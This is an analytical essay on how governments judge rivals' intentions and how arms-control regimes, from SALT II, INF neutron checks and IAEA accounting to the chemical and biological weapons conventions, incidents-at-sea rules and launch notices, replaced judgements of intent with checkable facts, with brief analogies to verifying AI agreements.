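*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how governments judged their rivals, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and on interviews with former officials. It covers British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939 and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. The explanation that fit the evidence best was that leaders and intelligence agencies each pay attention to different things. It did better than the explanations that observers judge a rival by its military strength or by its costly actions.

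Leaders trusted their own impressions, especially from meetings. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Their reasoning was sounder, because Hitler would have promised to stop at the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, whether he meant it or not.

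Chamberlain had also made a testable prediction. In March 1938 he told colleagues that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy of uniting Germans. A year later Hitler invaded what was left of the country, and Chamberlain concluded that he could no longer rely on Nazi assurances.

Reagan used the same method with a better result. He held long private talks with Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him almost as a friend. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, also considered the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the domestic reforms. By mid-1988 both believed that Soviet aims had changed. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had met Soviet leaders less often, never came to share that belief, though he saw the same concessions.

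Carter's advisers disagreed just as sharply about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, already believed the Soviet Union was following an expansionist plan. Carter now agreed, partly because he felt the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed the understanding they had reached in Vienna that June. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration with mainly defensive motives. The three men could not agree on what the invasion meant, even though a full-scale invasion is about as strong a signal as a state can send.

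Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. American agencies differed over Soviet aims in the late 1970s, but those that thought the Soviet Union more powerful also thought it more aggressive. The agencies sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then inferring intentions from the forecast. They did not revise their view of Soviet goals until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs. George Tenet, a later director of central intelligence, admitted that his profession was far better at "counting heads" than at working out what the people concerned were thinking.

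These findings are a problem for both sides of the theoretical dispute. Leaders did not follow Mearsheimer's advice to assume the worst on the basis of a rival's weapons. They also disagreed about which costly actions counted as signals. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, in which Jervis had placed some hope, had little influence on them.

This evidence is limited to three cases of Western democracies judging dictatorships, and Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose judgements were correct. The British military chiefs may have concentrated on German armaments partly because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job. Rosato later argued that the superpowers still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage at the end of the Cold War, so Reagan's warm words may overstate how far American policy had changed.

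If observers interpret signals so freely, it should help to decide in advance which act would count as proof. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, did this in July 1937, when he said he would not believe that Germany meant to attack Britain unless it abandoned the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, six weeks after his troops had entered Prague. Henderson's test was clear, but a hostile Germany could keep the agreement until very late. An unannounced satellite approach would be a better test because it would come before any attack, although perhaps not long before.

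### Why conversion time matters

A sound judgement of intent can go out of date within a few years. Suppose observers are 95% sure that a government is benign, and that each year there is a 10% chance of a hostile government replacing a benign one. With no new evidence, their confidence that the government in power is benign should fall to about 56% after five years.

How much a state's present intent matters to others depends on conversion time, the time it takes to turn a permitted capability to a forbidden use. If other states can notice a conversion and respond before it is complete, they can wait for visible preparations and don't need to know what the government wants today. If conversion is faster than that, they must judge the government's present intentions and keep that judgement up to date.

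Conversion time can shrink suddenly. After Cosmos 2612 changed its orbital plane in May 2026, it was only about a day away from ICEYE-X36.

Long preparations are also better evidence of intent, since a government with no use for them would be unlikely to fund years of work. But the extra time protects other states only if they estimate it correctly and use it. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff thought Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin warned that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, more than two years earlier than the Chiefs of Staff had estimated it would be ready.

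## How have treaties separated permitted from forbidden uses of the same equipment?

Because governments often misjudge their rivals' intentions, negotiators have tried to write rules that do not depend on such judgements. They usually pick something outsiders can check, such as the shape of an aircraft or the weight of plutonium in a store, and agree to judge compliance by it. Since the 1970s they have tried at least five versions of this method.

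### Bombers that had to look different

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or bombers equipped with cruise missiles whose range exceeded 600 kilometres. A B-52 counted towards the lower limit if it was equipped with such cruise missiles, but not if it carried only ordinary bombs. Outsiders could not reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead by examining it, monitoring its tests or noting what carried it, according to the preface to Ron Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles in SALT II.

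The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, counted a plane of a heavy bomber type toward its limits unless the plane had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission, such as the lack of a bomb bay. The owner therefore had to show that a plane should not count, and the other side had to be able to verify the differences by national technical means, mostly satellite photographs. The Soviet Union, for example, used 31 Bison bombers as tankers and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

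The test for existing bombers was weaker. A B-52 without cruise missiles stayed out of the lower count if it looked different from the outside, even if the difference had nothing to do with carrying missiles. The US Air Force added curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage on the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, solely so that Soviet satellites could identify them. A B-52 without the fairings could still have carried the missiles, but the air force would have had to fit and load them, and train crews, without anyone noticing. A functional difference gives better protection because rebuilding a bomb bay takes longer than leaving off fairings.

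The two governments could not agree on a visible test for some aircraft. The United States worried that the Soviet Backfire, a medium bomber, could reach America if it refuelled in the air. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire intercontinental range and would build no more than 30 a year. American intelligence could roughly check the production rate, but the rest of the statement was a promise about intent.

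Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, says that both honoured its terms until 1986. But Schneider (2026), an analyst at the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, quotes a December 1985 report by President Reagan that listed SALT II among the agreements the Soviet Union had violated. One charge was that the SS-25, a long-range missile, was a prohibited new type. The treaty allowed each side one new type, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on another missile. A missile counted as new if, for example, it differed from an older type by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards a target). Soviet officials said the SS-25 was an improved version of the older SS-13.

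Satellite photographs do not show throw-weight. Analysts estimate it partly from the radio data that a missile transmits during a test, and Soviet engineers had encrypted much of that data. The American bombers were much easier to count. The United States openly exceeded the 1,320 limit in November 1986 by putting its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service.

### Missiles that counted as their type

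Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. SALT II therefore classified missiles by type. If either side had flight-tested a type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet Union had flight-tested the SS-18 and SS-19 with both single and multiple warheads, so even those carrying a single warhead counted towards the stricter limit on multiple-warhead missiles.

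Outsiders checked flight tests, in which radars could follow the warheads as they separated. Tests were hard to avoid because a missile has to turn and release each warhead on its own path, and a general would hesitate to rely on an untested mechanism, as with anti-satellite missiles.

The treaty counted launchers the same way. If a type of launcher had been developed and tested for multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where launchers for different missiles looked alike, the Soviet Union agreed to count them all. Treaty data published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, lists 1,046 multiple-warhead missile launchers for the United States and 704 for the Soviet Union in November 1978. The limit was 1,200, so both governments could accept some overcounting.

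START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet strategic nuclear forces, attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. For a new type, this was the largest number it had been flight-tested with, according to the treaty text on the website of the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. The parties also agreed not to test or deploy a missile with more than its attributed number. Negotiators still made exceptions, such as for the old Soviet SS-11. It could carry up to three warheads that could not be aimed independently, and the Federation of American Scientists' notes on the treaty show that these did not count as separate warheads.

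A state could cheat by loading a missile with more warheads than it had tested on that type, though they might not work. It could also legally load fewer than the maximum and store the rest, ready to put back in a crisis. This second possibility undermines type counting less, because the rule already counts each missile as carrying the maximum.

Type counting would be easy to apply to AI in one respect, because identical copies of a model have identical abilities, so testing one copy is enough. But the health ministry's flaw-finding model writes working exploits, so a type rule would count it as an attack tool. The ministry could accept that if the agreement limited the number of such tools, but not if it banned them.

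### One neutron reading

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The SS-25, with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres, remained legal, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases. Both missiles travelled on trucks inside sealed canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

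Opening every canister would have settled the matter but exposed a modern missile that the treaty allowed. The negotiators chose instead to measure the fast neutrons coming out of the canister, because plutonium emits neutrons and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The procedure had four main steps:

1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors took reference readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the results.
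2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while the escorts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading differed from the reference by no more than 50%, the missile passed. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Three similar warheads should emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so the 50% margin allowed for imprecise readings without letting a normal three-warhead SS-20 through. The Americans learned very little about the warhead's design from the measurement, so the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much, hardly arose.

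An SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron check, leaving the random opening as the only safeguard. If one of nine canisters at a base hid such a missile, opening one at random would reveal it one time in nine. Six independent inspections would have just over a half chance of finding it. The cheater would also need to hide two more warheads and fit them before using the missile at full strength.

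The reading depended on a large inspection system. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official American history, gives early estimates of up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. In the first 60 days, American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk around the clock. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), they had the right to do this at a plant making a permitted missile if one of that missile's stages looked like a stage of a banned missile.

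The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* describes a "low" technology approach in which inspectors mostly looked at things and measured their length, diameter and weight. The two main exceptions were the neutron detectors and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 of their declared missiles of the banned types, and there is no public report of inspectors finding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. But the inspectors could visit only declared sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a banned type of missile, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty. Soviet officials replied that the missiles no longer belonged to them.

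#### The missile that broke the treaty

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a missile's range, which a neutron detector cannot measure. Inspection rights under the treaty had expired in 2001, before the United States began accusing Russia of violating it in 2013. The United States later identified the weapon as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) recounts that Russia denied the charge and that a 2016 meeting of the treaty's commission did not settle it.

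The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had used this rule to hide a violation. He said Russia had tested the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

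The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said the missile probably looked identical to the Kalibr, a cruise missile Russia fires from ships. He also worried that it used the same kind of launcher as the Iskander, a permitted missile system (The Moscow Times, 2017). Under a type rule, every Iskander launcher might then have counted as a violation. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI, an American security foundation.

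The neutron method has outlasted the INF Treaty. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* traces the equipment used under New START, a later US-Russian treaty, back to the INF detectors. Inspectors used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a similar exercise in Switzerland, for an imagined agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near military bases. Checking that weapons are absent reveals even less than counting warheads, because inspectors need not measure a weapon.

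### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same plant can make reactor fuel or, by enriching further, material for a bomb. Most states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise by tracking nuclear material.

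The IAEA begins with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The table's first three columns come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the last gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
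|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in fresh compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, the detection goals are not always strict enough to meet the principle, cited in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that detection time should roughly match conversion time. A state with stolen plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts in ten days, while an inspector who met the one-month goal might arrive almost three weeks later.

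Inspectors use seals, cameras, samples and visits to check the operator's accounts. At plants that handle material in bulk, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take a little at a time and hide the loss within that uncertainty. Other concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary include falsifying records, using dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

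A state can also build a plant it never declares, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA therefore tries to map every plausible path by which a state could obtain a significant quantity. According to its glossary, this analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to take any of the paths. Inspectors check whether the material is where the state says it is.

#### Iran

On 13 June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, that is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. No power reactor in Iran needed fuel enriched to that level. The stockpile was good evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, but not that it had decided to build one.

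Governments interpreted Iran's uranium stockpile differently in 2025. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons, and ordered an attack. A few days earlier, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said he could not provide assurance that the programme was "exclusively peaceful" until Iran resolved questions about its past activities (UN News, 2025). He was describing gaps in the evidence and did not claim to know what Iran planned.

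The IAEA then lost much of its accounting of Iran's nuclear material because of the war. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

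Iran said that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to an IAEA report described in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). As with Saddam Hussein's palaces, outsiders can infer little from the refusal, because reports by inspectors who found the uranium could also show an enemy where to bomb. The four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

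In June 2026, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a settlement, Grossi said Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Even a complete inventory of Iran's uranium would leave the pledge partly a matter of trust, but other governments would at least know how much Iran could use if it changed its mind.

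Accounting works for uranium because taking some reduces the stock at the plant. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would still balance after a theft.

### Bans on a purpose

The two treaties on chemical and biological weapons separate permitted from forbidden uses directly by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this purpose-based test the general purpose criterion.

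The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by the purpose for which a chemical is intended, so nobody can escape the treaty by inventing a new poison. The definition also covers chemicals that no government could ban outright. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but a cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town.

#### How inspectors check chemicals

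The wording about types and quantities gives inspectors something to examine. The convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink and which can also be turned into mustard gas.
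- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics that armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

States declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declarations with the equipment, records and samples. A factory that buys 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol should be able to show 50 tonnes' worth of ink or other products. The host can cover equipment or limit access to protect trade secrets, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

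By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but it could not be sure that the declarations were complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and in March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not on the convention's schedules at the time, so routine inspections did not cover them, although the general purpose criterion already banned them as weapons.

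Any party to the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, even an undeclared site, but none did in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared that finding nothing would clear a guilty state, or that others would demand inspections in return.

#### The same criterion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test, banning biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it has no schedules or inspectors, and the annual declarations added later are not a verification system. A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

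Quantity is also a poorer guide to intent in biology than in chemistry. A chemical attack on an army takes tonnes of material, which requires factories and storage. A laboratory can keep a few vials of anthrax for vaccine research and grow a large amount from them at any time.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, since anthrax does spread that way. Reagan's 1985 report accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but outsiders had no right to inspect the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected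 to Britain in 1989, confirmed the accusation in detail. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence programmes. Supporters replied that they did not expect the protocol to catch every cheat, but that a programme as large as the Soviet Biopreparat would be harder to hide if foreigners could ask to see its laboratories. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference without agreement.

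The supporters had a good point about deterrence, but the American objection also had some merit. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had set up a small germ-production plant in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy. Officials described both projects as defensive research into what an enemy might do, but a foreign inspector who found the model bomb would have had good reason to doubt that.

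The two conventions ban purposes in similar words but have had very different results. A promise not to use AI against foreign hospitals would resemble the biological convention unless the parties also agreed which records a government must keep and who could compare them with the work it has declared.

### The five devices compared

The table gives the two conventions separate rows because they share a criterion but not a way of checking it.

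| Device | Fact that replaced the question of intent | Cheating that remained possible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible differences (SALT II) | Features of an aircraft in satellite photographs | Fitting missiles to an unmarked bomber | Bombers were easy to count, but the Backfire needed a separate promise |
| Counting by type (SALT II, START I) | The largest number of warheads in a flight test | Loading untested extra warheads, or returning stored ones to missiles | Worked without looking inside missiles, but overcounted some |
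| Neutron reading (INF Treaty) | The pattern of neutrons outside a canister | Hiding missiles elsewhere, or an SS-20 with one warhead | No public report of a hidden SS-20; the treaty ended over a missile's range |
| Material accounting (IAEA) | The amount and location of uranium and plutonium | Secret plants, or small thefts hidden in measurement error | Measured Iran's stockpile until June 2025, then lost track of it |
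| Ban by purpose with inspections (chemical weapons) | Types and quantities of chemicals compared with declared work | Undeclared stocks, unlisted agents and misuse of common chemicals | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but attacks continued |
| Ban by purpose without inspections (biological weapons) | None that parties had a right to check | A full weapons programme under civilian cover | The Soviet programme continued for years, and the protocol talks failed in 2001 |

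## Which confidence-building measures have worked?

Confidence-building measures don't limit weapons, so their success is harder to define than that of a treaty whose results can be counted, for example in destroyed missiles. Some of the best-known measures are binding, although Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes such measures as voluntary and non-binding.

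A confidence-building measure could be said to have "worked" in four senses: the parties kept their obligations, dangerous incidents became rarer, the measure helped to defuse a crisis, or it helped one government to read another's intentions correctly. These do not always go together. For example, a state can submit every form on time and lie on all of them. A hotline may prevent a war even if it carries only one useful message in a decade.

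Except for whether governments kept their obligations, all of these depend on a guess about what would have happened without the measure. Governments often sign such agreements when relations are improving, so incidents might have become rarer anyway. They also prefer to sign agreements they already expect to keep. The most useful evidence therefore comes from periods when relations worsened after a measure was in place, and from comparing rivals that had an agreement with rivals that did not.

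### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. For most of a decade, Soviet and American crews had been bumping each other's ships, buzzing them with aircraft and staging mock attacks. The two navies negotiated rules in less than eight months and signed them in May 1972.

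The rules, as Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets them out, cover what crews do when they meet:

- Ships must keep well clear of one another and must not disrupt the other side's formations.
- Ships on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with caution, especially when a ship is launching or recovering aircraft, and must not perform aerobatics overhead.
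- Each side must warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities on the high seas.

The agreement set no minimum distance in metres and did not restrict either side's ships or weapons. A captain could see most violations from the bridge and photograph them. Nobody had to establish why a pilot had simulated an attack, because the rule forbade simulated attacks for any reason.

The navies could complain to each other directly and met every year to review the incidents. According to Pedrozo, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since a count that averages 100 would normally stay between about 80 and 120. But the first agreement limiting strategic missiles was also signed in 1972, and warmer relations may have made both navies more careful.

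The agreement's performance in bad years is more persuasive. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. The annual meetings also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet crews of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in protest, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.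 The Americans declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn had changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers. Lehman was a critic of détente, which makes his praise somewhat more credible. He also describes a specific complaint followed by a specific change, a connection that the fall in the yearly count cannot show.

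The rules helped less when the two sides disagreed about where a ship could sail. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The United States claimed a right to sail through Soviet territorial waters there, which the Soviet Union denied. The two governments settled that question in a separate statement on the law of the sea in 1989.

The agreement is still in force. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review meetings have taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. In 2016, a Russian fighter did a barrel roll around an American reconnaissance plane, which *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) called a rare hiccup.

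#### Why China has no equivalent

The United States and China have had hundreds of military incidents at sea and in the air but have no similar agreement. Chinese officials said that one would imply a hostility that did not exist, so American officials sought alternatives. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a non-binding set of rules with much the same content. That year Pacific navies, including China's, also adopted a code for unplanned encounters. But Alberque and colleagues found that China refuses to apply the rules in waters it claims and does not apply the code to its coast guard.

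Those two exceptions leave out many of the encounters that matter. When five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, only one belonged to the navy, and two cargo ships did the most dangerous manoeuvring. Pedrozo gave this as one reason to reject an Incidents at Sea agreement with China. Another was that the two countries had irreconcilable views of what foreign warships may do within 200 nautical miles of a coast. His argument that the Chinese navy was too weak to deserve such a deal is now much less convincing, but the legal disagreement remains. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a global navy and wanted the same freedom to sail that the Americans did.

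Samson recommended that states hold similar talks about encounters between military satellites. She noted that a fixed minimum distance between satellites would work poorly in orbit, and the 1972 agreement did without one. But satellites have no crews to watch and signal each other, so the parties would first have to agree whose tracking data to use at the annual meeting.

### Notices of missile launches

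A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine may take much less. An officer who sees an unexpected launch therefore has minutes to decide whether it is a test. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. A notice stays valid for four days, which allows for bad weather.

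The other side can compare the launch notice with what its satellites and radars detect. If a state announced a test but launched an attack, the missile's path would soon stop matching the declared target area. The main drawback for the sender is that foreign intelligence services learn when to watch.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since the agreement took effect. In February 2023 Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, but it says it kept sending notices. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the notices have apparently continued. Most of the compliance record is confidential, so outsiders have to rely largely on the absence of complaints.

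Launch notices can be accurate and useful even when the launch is an act of war. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it sent the warning about 30 minutes before the launch. The warning did not protect the people of Dnipro, but it let American officers know that the missile was not the start of a nuclear attack on the United States.

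#### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told foreign governments, including Russia's, about the launch weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars.

The rocket was larger than the ones scientists usually launched from Andøya and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. On radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have carried a single warhead to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was switched on. Within minutes officers could see that the rocket would not land in Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard.

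Some specialists have called this the closest the world came to nuclear war after 1991, while others doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously considered launching missiles. Russia's fairly good relations with the West probably helped. Norway had given notice as it was supposed to, but the notice failed because it never got from the office that received it to the people who needed it.

The 1988 agreement reduces this risk by sending notices through permanent centres in Washington and Moscow, but it did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The centre never opened, as the plan stalled over money, legal liability, tax and American missile defences, which Russia opposed. Norway took a simpler step in 2004, when it let foreign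 visitors see the Andøya site.

#### The Hague Code of Conduct

That visit took place under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to file a yearly declaration about their programmes. Membership grew from 93 states at the start to 143 in November 2022, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). It had reached 145 by August 2026, but China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel had still not joined.

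About a third of members filed the yearly declaration in 2005. A few years later more than two-thirds did, partly because states with nothing to declare could use a simplified form. Those simplified filings raised the rate but added little information, since countries without missiles were not a concern.

Members exchange launch notices in confidence, so there is no public figure for the share of launches they announce. Maitre and Meyzonnade wrote that announcing long-range tests and space launches had become general practice, but Alberque and colleagues called compliance spotty. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States started only in 2010. The code sets no deadline for a notice and does not define exactly which missiles it covers, so even members with access to every notice might disagree about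 the share of launches announced.

When notice of a missile test is voluntary, the launching state decides how much warning to give and whom to tell, as China's practice shows. In September 2024 China warned several governments before its first test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific since 1980. On 6 July 2026 it fired another long-range missile over the Pacific, from a submarine. American officials complained that China had given two hours' notice at most and had not told every country concerned. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, in a statement published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry, among others. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that the notice had been a goodwill gesture and called the criticism "political manipulation", according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political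 manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

Li was right that China had broken no agreement. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (nonproliferation.eu, 2026) notes that China has not joined the code. But this also limits what others can learn from a late notice, because a state that has not promised to give notice could be late for almost any reason.

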